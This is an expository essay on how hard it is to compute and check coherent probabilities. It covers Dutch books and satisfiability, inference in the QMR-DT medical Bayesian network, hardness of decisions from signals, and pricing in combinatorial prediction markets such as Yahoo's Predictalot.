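Perhaps we should excuse agents for being incoherent if coherence is so hard to check. Preto, Fermé and Finger (2022), in *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria*, consider a small brewery that tries to predict the prices of two dominant competitors. The brewery knows that the competitors will settle into an equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing its own price alone, but it doesn't know which one. Checking whether its probabilities fit any distribution over the equilibria can be NP-complete, and they suggest that this difficulty might explain some bad management. But they also suggest that if most cases are as easy as the experiments on random lists indicate, the brewery's real problem is that it knows too little about the market. They have no data on actual breweries, so both explanations are speculative.

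According to the Dutch book argument, an incoherent agent can be sold a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but someone has to find those bets. If a bookmaker could always tell quickly whether a Dutch book exists, the same method would solve probabilistic satisfiability quickly, and P would equal NP.

Suppose an agent prices each of 50 long statements at 0.99, and a bookmaker considers selling it a ticket on each one that pays 1 if the statement is true. The agent would pay 49.5 for all 50 tickets. If the statements cannot all be true, it collects at most 49 and is sure to lose at least 0.5. If they are all true, it collects 50 and the bookmaker loses 0.5. To find out whether they can all be true, the bookmaker must solve a satisfiability problem. Without the answer, the bookmaker cannot rule out a loss, even if the bets are in fact a Dutch book.

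An agent that is certain of all 50 statements has less protection. It pays 50 for tickets that can never return more than 50, so the bookmaker can sell them at no risk without checking whether the statements conflict. If they do, the agent loses at least 1.

A coherent agent can always prove its coherence with a short list of cases and their probabilities. Proving incoherence may be harder. A Dutch book is also short, since it needs only one stake per formula, but it may be hard to show that it wins in all 2^n cases. If every incoherent list of probabilities had a short, quickly checkable proof of incoherence, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, which most complexity theorists doubt.

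One response is to require only that an agent avoid the Dutch books that a bounded bookmaker could find, and logical induction uses a standard of this kind. It is hard to say what this standard rules out for a single finite list. For any particular list, some program already contains the right stakes and can print them immediately, so "could find" makes sense only for a method that must work on many lists.

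The bookmaker can also choose which events to ask about. Suppose it multiplies two large primes and shows the agent only the product. The agent knows that the product has exactly two prime factors but cannot find them, so it gives probability 1/2 to the statement that the second-to-last binary digit of the smaller factor is 1. We can write the multiplication as a logical formula that only one pair of factors satisfies, so the digit is determined and the agent's probabilities are incoherent. The bookmaker knows the digit because it chose the primes, so it can take the winning side of the bet at a price of 1/2, even against an agent with the same computing power.

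## Diagnosis from known causes

A doctor who knows which diseases cause which symptoms, and how often, has a coherent prior that fits in a modest database. She never has to check it for a Dutch book, because every probability follows from the same numbers. The difficulty is conditioning on a patient's symptoms. Because there are finitely many possible cases, a program can always do this, which isn't true of conditioning on an exact gauge reading. But the program may take longer than anyone can wait.

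Bayesian networks store priors of this kind. In the definition that Huggins (2013) gives in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a network is a diagram with one point for each variable and arrows that never form a loop. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents, and a table lists its probabilities for every combination of the parents' values. The probability of a complete case is the product of one entry from each table:

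P(x₁, ..., xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × ... × P(xₙ given its parents)

The probability of one complete case is easy to compute. But the answer to a question such as "how likely is pneumonia, given this fever?" depends on the total probability of all the complete cases that include a fever, and the number of such cases can grow exponentially with n.

### The QMR-DT network

Quick Medical Reference (QMR) was one of the largest medical expert systems of the 1980s, and researchers at Stanford turned its knowledge base into a Bayesian network called QMR-DT (for "decision-theoretic"). The network has about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results, according to Jaakkola and Jordan's *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (1999). Published counts differ slightly between versions, and *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* gives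 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. The prior probabilities of the diseases came from records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984, according to Shwe and Cooper's *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network*.

The network assumes that diseases occur independently, and that findings are independent once we know which diseases the patient has. *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* notes that some findings have as many as 150 possible causes. Even with both independence assumptions, a full table for such a finding would need 2^150 rows.

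QMR-DT avoids these tables with a rule called noisy-OR. Each disease that is present has one independent chance to cause the finding, and the finding is absent only if all these chances fail. The rule needs one number per arrow, plus a small "leak" probability for causes outside the model. The whole prior takes about 45,000 numbers, although 534 diseases can combine in 2^534 ways.

A toy version with two diseases and no leak is enough to show how this works.

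| | Prior probability | Chance of causing fever | Chance of causing a cough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Disease B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a patient has both diseases, the probability of no fever is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the doctor doesn't know which diseases the patient has but sees no fever, the probability of A falls from 0.1 to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.02. Disease B doesn't affect this result, because it contributes the same factor to the numerator and the denominator, and the two cancel.

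If the patient does have a fever, the probability of A rises to about 0.48, and the two diseases, which were independent before the doctor saw the fever, become dependent. If a further test shows that B is present, B accounts for the fever and the probability of A drops to 0.17. If the test shows that B is absent, A is certain, since nothing else in the toy model causes fever.

### The cost of a positive finding

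Heckerman (1989), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, devised a method called Quickscore that exploits the ease of negative findings. The probability that a finding is absent is a product with one factor per disease. For fever the factors are 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.92 and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9, so the probability of no fever is 0.828. The same calculation gives 0.855 for no cough and 0.7735 for neither. One can then find the probability of both symptoms by adding and subtracting these:

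P(fever and cough) = 1 − 0.828 − 0.855 + 0.7735 = 0.0905

To get the probability of A, we repeat the sum with A assumed present, which gives 1 − 0.18 − 0.45 + 0.085 = 0.455. Multiplying this by A's prior of 0.1 gives 0.0455, and dividing that by 0.0905 gives about 0.50.

With two positive findings the sum has four terms, one for each subset of those findings that is supposed absent. With m positive findings it has 2^m terms. A negative finding adds no terms, only an extra multiplication in each factor. The running time therefore grows in proportion to the number of diseases and the number of negative findings, but doubles with each additional positive finding.

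This was still a large gain over adding up all the combinations of 600 diseases. On a Macintosh II, Quickscore could usually score nine positive findings in under a minute. But only a quarter of the 400 cases in the QMR team's test library took 15 minutes or less. Jaakkola and Jordan worked with 48 harder cases from conferences where doctors discuss difficult diagnoses. These had a median of 36 positive findings and a maximum of 61. Only four had 20 or fewer, and Quickscore solved those in an average of 26.9 seconds on a faster computer. If we assume the time doubles with each positive finding, these timings imply roughly the following:

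| Positive findings | Terms in the sum | Approximate time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.05 seconds |
| 20 | 1 million | 54 seconds |
| 36 (the median case) | 69 billion | 41 days |
| 61 (the largest case) | 2.3 × 10^18 | 3.8 million years |

Jaakkola and Jordan estimated an average of 50 years per case. That is far more than the table gives for the median case, and far less than the average would be if even one case had 61 findings, so it is best treated as a rough indication of scale. A computer a thousand times faster could handle about ten more findings in the same time. The median case would take an hour there, and the largest would still take thousands of years.

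### What makes a network hard or easy

A cleverer method might handle QMR-DT, but Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that no method can handle every network quickly unless P = NP. As Huggins summarizes the argument, a network can encode a logical formula. Each variable becomes a fair coin, each clause becomes a node that is true exactly when the coins satisfy the clause, and "and" nodes join the clauses. The last node has a positive probability exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The exact probability would again give the number of satisfying settings, so exact inference is also #P-hard.

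Inference is easy in some networks, such as a chain in which each day's weather depends only on the weather of the day before. A hundred days of "wet" or "dry" have 2^100 possible histories, but we can compute the probability that day 100 is wet in about a hundred short steps, because each step requires only the probability that the previous day was wet.

Treewidth captures the difference, and low treewidth also makes some lists of probabilities easy to check. To find a network's treewidth, we first link every two parents of the same variable and treat the arrows as links without direction. We then sort the variables into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree. Every two linked variables must share a group, and the groups that contain any one variable must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that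 makes this group as small as possible. In the weather example the groups are days 1 and 2, days 2 and 3, and so on, so the treewidth is 1.

The standard algorithm keeps a table for each group. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) state in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that its running time is exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network. They also prove that no algorithm can run in polynomial time on arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This hypothesis, stronger than P ≠ NP, holds that satisfiability for three-variable clauses takes at least c^n steps for some constant c above 1, where n is the number of variables.

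QMR-DT has a large treewidth. A finding with 150 possible causes links all 150 diseases to one another, so they must all share a group. In the conference cases, the largest set of mutually linked variables had a median size of 151.5, and a table for a group of that size would have more than 10^45 entries. Quickscore can still solve a case with nine positive findings because it uses the special form of noisy-OR. Kwisthout and colleagues allow for this, since their theorem concerns algorithms that accept any network, and an algorithm for a narrower class may exploit other properties of those networks.

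### When a rough answer is hard too

An approximate probability is usually enough for a doctor, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate inference is NP-hard. As Huggins reports it, the result covers estimates within either a fixed margin or a fixed factor of the true conditional probability. It also applies to randomised methods, unless they can solve every problem in NP.

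In the following simple case, a rough answer would settle a logical question. A fair coin puts an alarm in mode 1 or mode 2. In mode 1, the alarm rings if a random setting of 20 variables satisfies a particular formula. In mode 2, it rings if 39 other coins all land heads. The alarm rings, and the agent wants to know the probability that it is in mode 1.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the answer is 0. If at least one setting satisfies it, the alarm rings in mode 1 with probability at least 2^−20. That is about half a million times the probability of 39 heads, so the answer is above 0.99999. We could therefore tell from an estimate within 0.49 of the true answer whether the formula is satisfiable. With 20 variables we could try all the settings, but the same construction works for any number of variables if we add coins to match.

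The alarm's parts are deterministic, and Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, trace the hardness to networks that allow conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They found a fast randomised method for networks without such extremes. In Huggins's account, the condition is that as a variable's parents change, the ratio of the largest to the smallest probability of any of its values must not exceed some polynomial in the size of the network. Huggins concludes that determinism is "the enemy". In the toy medical model the ratio for fever is infinite, since a patient with neither disease cannot have a fever. A leak makes the ratio finite, though it may still be large.

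Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, describe another easy class. They measure the combined strength of all the dependencies in a network and give an approximation method whose running time grows as the fourth power of that measure. Exact inference remains NP-hard even for some networks in which the measure stays just above its minimum. So for some networks, a good estimate is provably easier to compute than the exact answer, unless P = NP.

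### Sampling

An agent can simulate many patients and count, just as it can estimate an expected utility by setting bits at random. The bound behind such estimates is Hoeffding's inequality. If a quantity lies between 0 and 1, the average of N independent draws is within ε of its expectation, except with probability at most δ, as long as

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence this is ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,500 draws, however large the network.

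Discarding the simulated patients who don't match the evidence raises the number of draws needed. If the evidence has probability 1/2, the number doubles. If it has probability 2^−40, getting 18,500 matching draws takes about 18,500 × 2^40, or 2 × 10^16, draws in total, which would take nearly eight months at a billion draws a second. The alarm example with an unsatisfiable formula has exactly this probability of ringing. An unremarkable patient record with 40 findings, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, would have the same probability.

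It may also be impossible to tell in advance how many draws will be enough. Dagum and Chavez point out that the number needed for a given relative error is inversely proportional to the probability being estimated, which is unknown.

A better method, likelihood weighting, simulates only the diseases and gives each simulated patient a weight equal to the probability that those diseases would produce the observed findings. It discards no simulated patients, but 72 per cent of them in the toy model have neither disease and so get a weight of zero if the real patient has a fever. When the findings are rare, a few simulated patients may have nearly all the weight, and the method can again take exponential time. The first attempts to use it with QMR-DT failed on the difficult conference cases. Shwe and Cooper added refinements that steer the simulation towards diseases that fit the findings, and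 got reasonable accuracy on two of those cases.

Jaakkola and Jordan avoided random draws by replacing the probability of a positive finding with a simpler upper bound. The bound has a separate factor for each disease, as the probability of a negative finding does. If y is the probability of no fever given the patient's diseases, the probability of fever is 1 − y, which is at most 1/(4y) because y(1 − y) never exceeds 1/4. In the toy model, 1/(4y) is 1/4, multiplied by 5 if A is present and by 2 if B is present. Using this bound gives a probability of A given fever of 0.5/1.4, or 0.36, whereas the correct answer is 0.48.

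That is a poor estimate, but the full method does better. It chooses the tightest bound from a family of bounds, and it skips the substitution for the findings where it would cause the most error. With 12 findings treated exactly, the method took 0.85 seconds on the four cases that Quickscore could solve, and its probabilities for the leading diseases agreed reasonably well with the exact ones. The other 44 cases had no exact answers, so Jaakkola and Jordan compared their results with long runs of the sampling method. Agreement between two approximations is some evidence that both are right, but they could share an error. More than twenty years later, *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) still described inference in such networks as intractable.

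Even drawing a sample can be hard when the sample has to match evidence. Ackerman and colleagues mention a random string of n digits and the output of a one-way function applied to it. Drawing a string and computing its output is quick, but drawing a string that could have produced a given output would mean reversing the function.

### Choosing without computing the probability

An agent that only has to choose needs to know which act has the higher desirability, not the exact probability of a disease. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu 2026), a preprint by a Yale economist, proves that finding the better act is in general no easier than computing that probability.

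Liu keeps the decision itself small, with a fixed, finite list of states, such as "sick" and "well", and a fixed prior, list of actions and table of positive payoffs. Only the test varies. The agent gets a signal and a complete description of the sampler that produced it, a circuit that takes the true state and some random bits and outputs a signal. The agent doesn't get a table of how probable each signal is in each state. An investor may be in this position, knowing how a company's accounts, managers and auditors produce its annual report but not how probable this particular report would be if the company were failing. QMR-DT also fits the description if the doctor cares about one disease and treats the others as the sampler's random bits.

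The method for choosing counts as tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the combined length of the sampler's description and the signal. The example uses the following payoffs.

| | Patient is sick | Patient is well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | 10 | 6 |
| Don't treat | 1 | 10 |

If the patient is sick with probability p, treating is worth 6 + 4p and not treating is worth 10 − 9p. These are equal at p = 4/13, or about 0.31, so the agent should treat when p is above that.

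**Exact choice.** Liu proves in Theorem 1 that, if P ≠ PP, a tractable method for always choosing the best action exists if and only if one action is best in every state. PP is the class of problems that can be solved by checking whether more than half of a polynomial-time program's random runs accept. The standard example is deciding whether a formula is true under more than half of the assignments of its variables. PP contains NP, so assuming P ≠ PP is at least as safe as assuming P ≠ NP.

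The proof turns any formula into a medical test. Suppose the patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy. The test assigns random values to the formula's variables, then beeps or stays silent, with the following probabilities of beeping.

| | Patient is sick | Patient is well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The setting makes the formula false | 3/16 | 10/16 |
| The setting makes the formula true | 5/16 | 8/16 |

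After a beep, the patient is sick with probability (3 + 2z)/13, where z is the fraction of settings that make the formula true. This probability ranges from 3/13 if the formula is always false to 5/13 if it is always true, and it is above the boundary of 4/13 exactly when z is above 1/2. So anyone who can choose correctly after a beep can tell whether a majority of settings satisfy the formula. Liu adds two more random bits so that the two actions never tie.

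The difficulty comes partly from requiring unreasonable precision. With 100 variables, one additional satisfying setting changes the probability of sickness by about 10^−31, and an agent that chooses wrongly so close to the boundary loses almost nothing. The number of signals isn't a source of difficulty, since the test has only two.

**Nearly best after every signal.** Theorem 2 removes this demand. The agent now only has to secure some fraction c of the best available expected payoff, but it must do so after every possible signal. The highest fraction it can secure without looking at the test is Liu's threshold. To find it, divide each payoff by the best payoff in the same state, take the worst ratio for each action, and pick the action whose worst ratio is highest:

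- Treating gives 10/10 and 6/10, so its worst ratio is 0.6.
- Not treating gives 1/10 and 10/10, so its worst ratio is 0.1.

The threshold is 0.6, and an agent reaches it by treating everybody. According to the theorem, no tractable deterministic method can guarantee any fraction above 0.6 unless P = NP.

The proof again uses a test that beeps or stays silent. Take two formulas, F and G. If the patient is sick, the test beeps when a random setting satisfies F, and if the patient is well, it beeps when the setting satisfies G. Suppose the agent hears a beep and its method, which guarantees 0.61, recommends treatment. Then the beep cannot prove that the patient is well, because treating a patient who is certainly well secures only 0.6. But it would prove this if G were satisfiable and F were not. So if either formula is satisfiable, F is, and we can discard G. If the method recommends no treatment,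 the same reasoning lets us discard F.

This is enough to solve satisfiability. For a formula with 100 variables, setting the first variable to true gives F, and setting it to false gives G. The method discards one, and we split the other on the second variable and continue. After 100 rounds a single setting of the variables is left, and if it doesn't satisfy the original formula, no setting does. If neither formula is satisfiable at some round, it doesn't matter which one the method discards, because the final check will fail either way.

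The figure of 0.6 depends on where we set the zero point of the payoff scale. If we add 90 to every payoff in the table, no preference changes, but the threshold becomes 0.96. In Jeffrey's theory the zero point is a convention, so a guarantee stated as a fraction has no fixed meaning. The argument still works if we restate it in terms of losses. On either scale, treating everybody never loses more than 4 compared with the best action, and the same reduction shows that no tractable method can guarantee a smaller loss after every signal.

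Liu's Theorem 3 lets an agent do badly after a few freak signals, requiring only that its average payoff over all signals be at least a fraction c of the best possible. The threshold is now the value of the best action chosen without a test, divided by the value of always knowing the state. If the patient is sick with probability 1/2, treating everybody is worth 8 and knowing the state is worth 10, so the threshold is 0.8. If the probability is 0.1, treating nobody is worth 9.1 and the threshold is 0.91.

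Beating this threshold is still intractable, though on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether two samplers have almost the same outputs or almost entirely different ones. No fast randomised method for this problem is known, and several cryptosystems would be insecure if one existed. In the proof, the test runs one sampler on sick patients and the other on healthy ones. If their outputs are almost entirely different, the signal nearly reveals the state, and a method that guarantees 0.85 must earn almost 8.5 on average. If their outputs are almost the same, no method can earn much more than 8. Running the method on simulated patients and averaging its payoffs therefore distinguishes the two cases. Theorem 4 extends the result to randomised methods that may fail with some fixed probability.

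### When there are few possible signals

The proofs about average performance use tests with exponentially many possible signals. Liu shows that sampling works when there are few. The agent uses the sampler's description to simulate N sick patients and N healthy ones, and records their signals. When the real signal arrives, the agent checks how often it occurred in each group and treats those frequencies as the true probabilities. Suppose sickness has prior probability 1/2 and the signal occurred 30 times among the sick and 90 times among the healthy. The estimated probability of sickness is then 1/4, which is below the treatment threshold of 4/13, so the agent doesn't treat. If the signal never occurred in the simulation, the agent takes some fixed action.

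Liu's bound on N grows in proportion to the number of possible signals. For the payoffs above and a prior of 1/2, these numbers are enough to reach 95 per cent of the best average payoff with 95 per cent confidence.

| Possible signals | Simulated patients in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | About 3,200 |
| 100 | About 46,000 |
| 2^40 | About 5 × 10^14 |

Liu shows that, in the worst case, no method that only runs the sampler forwards and counts can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

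The method succeeds on average with two signals, although Theorem 2 shows that two are already too many to guarantee success after each signal. These results are compatible because the beep in Theorem 2 may be extremely rare. If only one of the 2^100 settings satisfies F and none satisfies G, the simulation will never produce a beep. The agent then does not know what a beep means, but this hardly affects its average payoff. Jeffrey-Bolker coherence, however, requires even a rare event's desirability to fit with the rest.

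Liu conjectures, but does not prove, that a deterministic method can match the sampling method when there are few signals. The hardness results all concern the worst case. They show that every fast method fails on some tests, but not how common such tests are, and a test with known signal probabilities in each state is easy to use. Liu suggests that the worst case could matter if somebody designs the signal. A company that doesn't want investors to understand its report has a reason to make it hard to interpret.

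### Learning from other people's choices

Other people's behaviour can be a signal of this kind even when nobody is trying to be obscure. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) studies a group of honest people who want to know whether some statement is true. Each person begins with one private piece of evidence. In every round, they all announce which answer they think more likely, hear what their neighbours in the network announce, and update their beliefs.

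The first update is easy because the opening announcements reveal the neighbours' evidence. Suppose each piece of evidence is right 60 per cent of the time, and one person's evidence favours "false" while three neighbours announce "true". The person's evidence cancels one neighbour's, and the other two pieces each multiply the odds of "true" by 1.5, so the probability of "true" becomes 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.

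In the next round, each neighbour's announcement also reflects what that neighbour has heard, perhaps from people the listener can't see, and two neighbours may have listened to the same person. The listener has to consider all the combinations of private evidence that fit the announcements. Hązła and colleagues prove that the listener's task is already NP-hard. Over more rounds it becomes PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Approximating the answer is no easier, because their networks make the correct probability almost exactly 1 if a certain logical statement holds and almost exactly 0 if it doesn't.

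If people announce their exact probabilities instead of just "true" or "false", the calculation is still #P-hard in general, but it takes only polynomial time in a special model where all the evidence follows bell curves. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfect reasoners with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree, and in this model too the group usually ends up agreeing. Hązła and colleagues suggest that honest people may keep disagreeing in practice partly because the reasoning that would lead them to agree is intractable.

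## Pricing every bet on a 63-game tournament

In March 2010 Yahoo launched Predictalot, a game that had to price almost any statement its players could compose about the US men's college basketball tournament. Its designers could not list the questions in advance, as the designers of a diagnostic program list diseases. *announcing Predictalot! (and we mean alot)* (Pennock, 2010) gave examples such as "Duke will advance further than UNC" and "Every final four team name will start with U". Players bet points instead of money and could sell their bets at any time, even during a match.

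The tournament has 64 teams and each game eliminates one, so there are 63 games and 2^63 (about 9.2 quintillion) ways for them to turn out. Every set of these outcomes is a possible bet, and Pennock (2010) counts 2^(2^63) such bets in *Implementing a 9.2 Quintillion Outcome Prediction Market*.

Bookmakers usually avoid this problem by offering a short list of bets and pricing each one separately. A large bet on Duke to win the championship then has no effect on the odds for Duke's first game, even though Duke must win that game to become champion. Predictalot was meant to derive all its prices from a single probability distribution, which every bet would update.

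### Hanson's market maker

Predictalot used a rule by the economist Robin Hanson, the logarithmic market scoring rule. A program, the market maker, sells shares in any event to anyone who wants them and buys them back on request. A share pays 1 point if the event happens and nothing otherwise. For each outcome ω, let q(ω) be the number of shares that will pay out if ω occurs. The market maker computes

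C(q) = b × ln(the sum of e^(q(ω)/b) over all outcomes ω)

and charges each customer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The number b sets how much trading it takes to move the prices. If we call e^(q(ω)/b) the weight of outcome ω, the current price of an event is

P(E) = (total weight of the outcomes in which E happens) / (total weight of all outcomes)

These prices are the probabilities of one distribution, so they are coherent, and nobody can make a Dutch book against the market maker. If a trader thinks an event is more probable than its price, they expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

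The market maker can lose only a limited number of points. Suppose it starts with no shares sold and outcome ω occurs. It owes q(ω) and has collected C(q) − C(0). Because e^(q(ω)/b) is one term of the sum, C(q) is at least q(ω), so the loss is at most C(0). With N outcomes, C(0) is b ln N. For 2^63 outcomes, this is 63 × b × ln 2, or about 43.7b. Running 63 separate markets, one for each game, would risk the same amount, so Hanson's rule needs no extra subsidy to cover all the combinations, although it does need more computation to evaluate the sums.

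### Four teams and eight outcomes

Suppose A plays B, C plays D, and the winners meet in a final. The eight possible outcomes each start with weight 1, and we set b = 100.

A first trader buys 109.9 shares in "A is champion". This number is 100 × ln 3, so the purchase triples the weight of the two outcomes in which A wins the final. The total weight rises from 8 to 12, and the trader pays 100 × ln(12/8), or about 40.5 points. A second trader then buys the same number of shares in "C is champion". The total weight rises from 12 to 16, and this trader pays 100 × ln(16/12), or about 28.8 points.

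| Bet | Opening price | After the first trade | After the second trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is champion | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| C is champion | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.375 |
| A wins its first game | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| C wins its first game | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| A and C both win their first games | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| A wins more games than C | 0.375 | 0.583 | 0.438 |

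Each trade named only one event, but it changed the prices of most of the others.

It also had the side effect of making the market treat two games as related, although neither trader said anything about a relation between them. After the second trade, A and C each win their first game with probability 0.625. If those games were independent, both teams would win with probability 0.625 × 0.625, or about 0.391, but the price is 0.375. Chen, Goel and Pennock (2008) point out this effect with a similar example in *Pricing Combinatorial Markets for Tournaments*.

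### Counting by asking for a price

The first trade also shows why exact prices are hard to compute. Someone who knew only that 109.9 shares cost 40.5 points in the opening market could work out that the purchase had multiplied the total weight by 1.5. Since it tripled the weight of the winning outcomes, they must have been a quarter of the total, or two out of eight. Chen, Goel and Pennock use this calculation to prove that pricing is #P-hard. If players can bet on logical formulas, the price of the first bet gives the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, and counting those assignments is #P-complete.

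*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) shows that pricing often remains hard even when the market allows only very simple bets. Suppose players can bet only that at least one of two named events will happen. A trader can still use the market to count the outcomes that satisfy a complicated formula, by betting on its clauses one at a time. With n events and k clauses, the trader buys enough shares in each clause to multiply the weight of every outcome that satisfies it by 2^n. An outcome that satisfies all k clauses ends up with weight 2^(kn), and any other outcome has at most 2^((k−1)n). If at least one outcome satisfies the whole formula, all the outcomes that don't satisfy it together weigh less than that one. The total weight divided by 2^(kn), rounded down, is then the number of satisfying outcomes, and the trader can recover the total from the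 prices quoted along the way.

In a race with n horses where players can bet only that a particular horse will finish in a particular position, the total weight is a sum over all n! finishing orders, and each term is a product with one factor per horse. This sum is the permanent of an n × n table, so it is #P-hard to compute. Bets of the form "horse A beats horse B" are also #P-hard to price.

For the bets on positions, Hanson's prices are hard to compute, but coherent prices are not. Every horse finishes in one position and every position goes to one horse, so each row and each column in a coherent table of prices must sum to 1. Garrett Birkhoff proved that any table of non-negative numbers with this property fits some distribution over finishing orders. Chen and colleagues propose an approximate market maker that keeps such a table. When someone buys shares, it raises the corresponding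 entry, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until they all sum to nearly 1. It stores n² numbers instead of n!, and its possible loss is still bounded.

### Bets that leave the network simple

Chen, Goel and Pennock found a set of tournament bets for which Hanson's exact prices are easy to compute. People can bet that a team will win a given game, that it will win the game if it gets that far, or that it will beat a particular opponent if they meet.

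The method stores the distribution as a Bayesian network with one variable for the winner of each game and arrows that run backwards in time, from the final to the earlier rounds. In the four-team market after the first trade, the final's table gives A probability 1/2 and the other three teams 1/6 each. In the table for the game between A and B, the winner is certain if either team is champion, since the champion must have won this game. If C or D is champion, A and B each have probability 1/2 of having won it. The price of "A wins its first game" is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 2/3, as before.

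The trade changed only the final's table. In general, a bet on a game changes the tables for that game and the later games on the path to the final, but not the shape of the network. Updating the network for n teams takes on the order of n³ steps, or about 262,000 for 64 teams, ignoring constant factors.

This doesn't work if the arrows follow the order of play, because the bets create dependencies between first-round games that such a network cannot represent. If bettors may bet only on who would win a particular match-up, the dependencies disappear and the arrows can follow the order of play. The market then amounts to 2,016 separate markets, one for each pair of teams. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock and Xia, 2012) extends the approach from tournaments to combinatorial markets in general.

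But the restriction rules out many of the bets that made Predictalot attractive, even one as simple as "Duke will advance further than UNC."

### What Predictalot did

Predictalot kept the large set of bets and estimated the prices by importance sampling. The program could not easily draw tournaments at random according to the market's own probabilities, so it drew them from a simpler distribution and corrected for the difference, much as likelihood weighting does for simulated patients. For each drawn tournament ω, it calculated q(ω) by going through the past bets and adding up the shares that would pay. It gave the tournament the weight e^(q(ω)/b), divided by the probability of drawing it. The estimated price of a bet was the total weight of the drawn tournaments in which it won, divided by the total weight of all the drawn tournaments.

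If the simpler distribution rarely produces tournaments that are likely under the market's prices, a few draws dominate the estimate. Chen, Goel and Pennock suggest drawing tournaments in proportion to the shares sold on them, but offer no guarantee of accuracy.

Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), citing Pennock, report in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* that the distribution Predictalot sampled from fitted the market's beliefs less and less well as the tournament went on, and that prices became volatile. The program also drew one set of tournaments to quote a price and a fresh set to carry out the trade, so that players couldn't keep asking until chance produced a quote that was too low. The fresh draw meant that some players paid prices significantly different from those they had seen.

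Drawing fresh tournaments can also make prices incoherent. All prices estimated from a single set of weighted tournaments fit together exactly, even if they are inaccurate, because the set is itself a probability distribution. But when prices come from different sets, "Duke wins the championship" could briefly cost more than "Duke reaches the final".

### A guarantee with conditions

*An Efficient Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Pricing Combinatorial Prediction Markets for Tournaments* (Xia and Pennock, 2011) gives a sampling method that, with high probability, estimates prices to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. The bet must be written as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a list of conditions joined by "and". Many Predictalot bets have a reasonably short description of this kind. For example, Duke advances further than UNC if, in at least one round, Duke wins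 and UNC doesn't.

The method picks an alternative at random, favouring the more probable ones, and draws a tournament in which that alternative is true. The bet therefore wins in every tournament drawn, so an improbable bet needs no more draws than a probable one. If Duke wins three games and UNC wins one, two of the alternatives are true (rounds two and three), so the method halves that tournament's weight to avoid counting it twice.

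The guarantee in Xia (2012), *Generalized Weighted Model Counting*, assumes that some tree-shaped network gives each complete tournament outcome a probability within a constant factor of its market price. Players may not bet in a way that keeps this true. Even when it is true, the guarantee calls for many draws. For ten alternatives, a factor of 2 and an error of 10 per cent, Xia's formula gives 64 million draws, and the estimate may still miss with probability up to 1/4, though repetition can lower that. Xia says it isn't clear how well the method works in practice. For bets made of "or" clauses joined by "and", Xia and Pennock can guarantee only a fixed margin of error, which is of little use when the bet's price is tiny.

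### Repairing prices after the fact

Kroer and colleagues let prices become incoherent and then repair them. Their market maker runs a separate small market for each quantity of interest, such as the number of games Duke wins. Trading in each market is fast, but prices in different markets can be inconsistent, which lets a trader make a riskless profit (arbitrage).

Suppose two separate markets, each with b = 100, price "A wins its first game" at 0.5 and "A is champion" at 0.8. A trader buys 69.3 shares in the first event for 40.5 points and sells 69.3 shares in the second for 51.1 points. These trades move both prices to 2/3. If A becomes champion, the two payouts cancel. If A loses its first game, neither kind of share pays out. If A wins that game but not the championship, the trader collects another 69.3 points. So even a trader who knows nothing about basketball gains at least 10.5 points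 whatever happens.

Kroer and colleagues prove that the largest guaranteed profit equals a measure of distance between the current prices and the nearest coherent ones. For Hanson's rule, the measure is b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. The market maker can therefore protect itself by making the arbitrage trade first. It keeps the 10.5 points, and its prices become coherent.

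To find the nearest coherent prices, the method starts with a few possible outcomes of the whole tournament and computes the best prices that a mixture of them would give. It then uses an integer-programming solver, a program that searches for whole-number solutions to linear constraints, to find another outcome that would bring the mixture closer, adds that outcome, and repeats. Column generation checks lists of probabilities in a similar way, and in both methods each search can take exponential time in the worst case. If a new trade interrupts the search, the market maker moves to the best prices found so far, as long as the move cannot lose it money.

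Kroer and colleagues tested this by replaying 63,689 of the 93,036 bets in Predictalot's records through three market makers. The first priced each market independently, the second enforced some simple constraints between markets, and the third also searched for fully coherent prices, for up to 30 minutes at a time.

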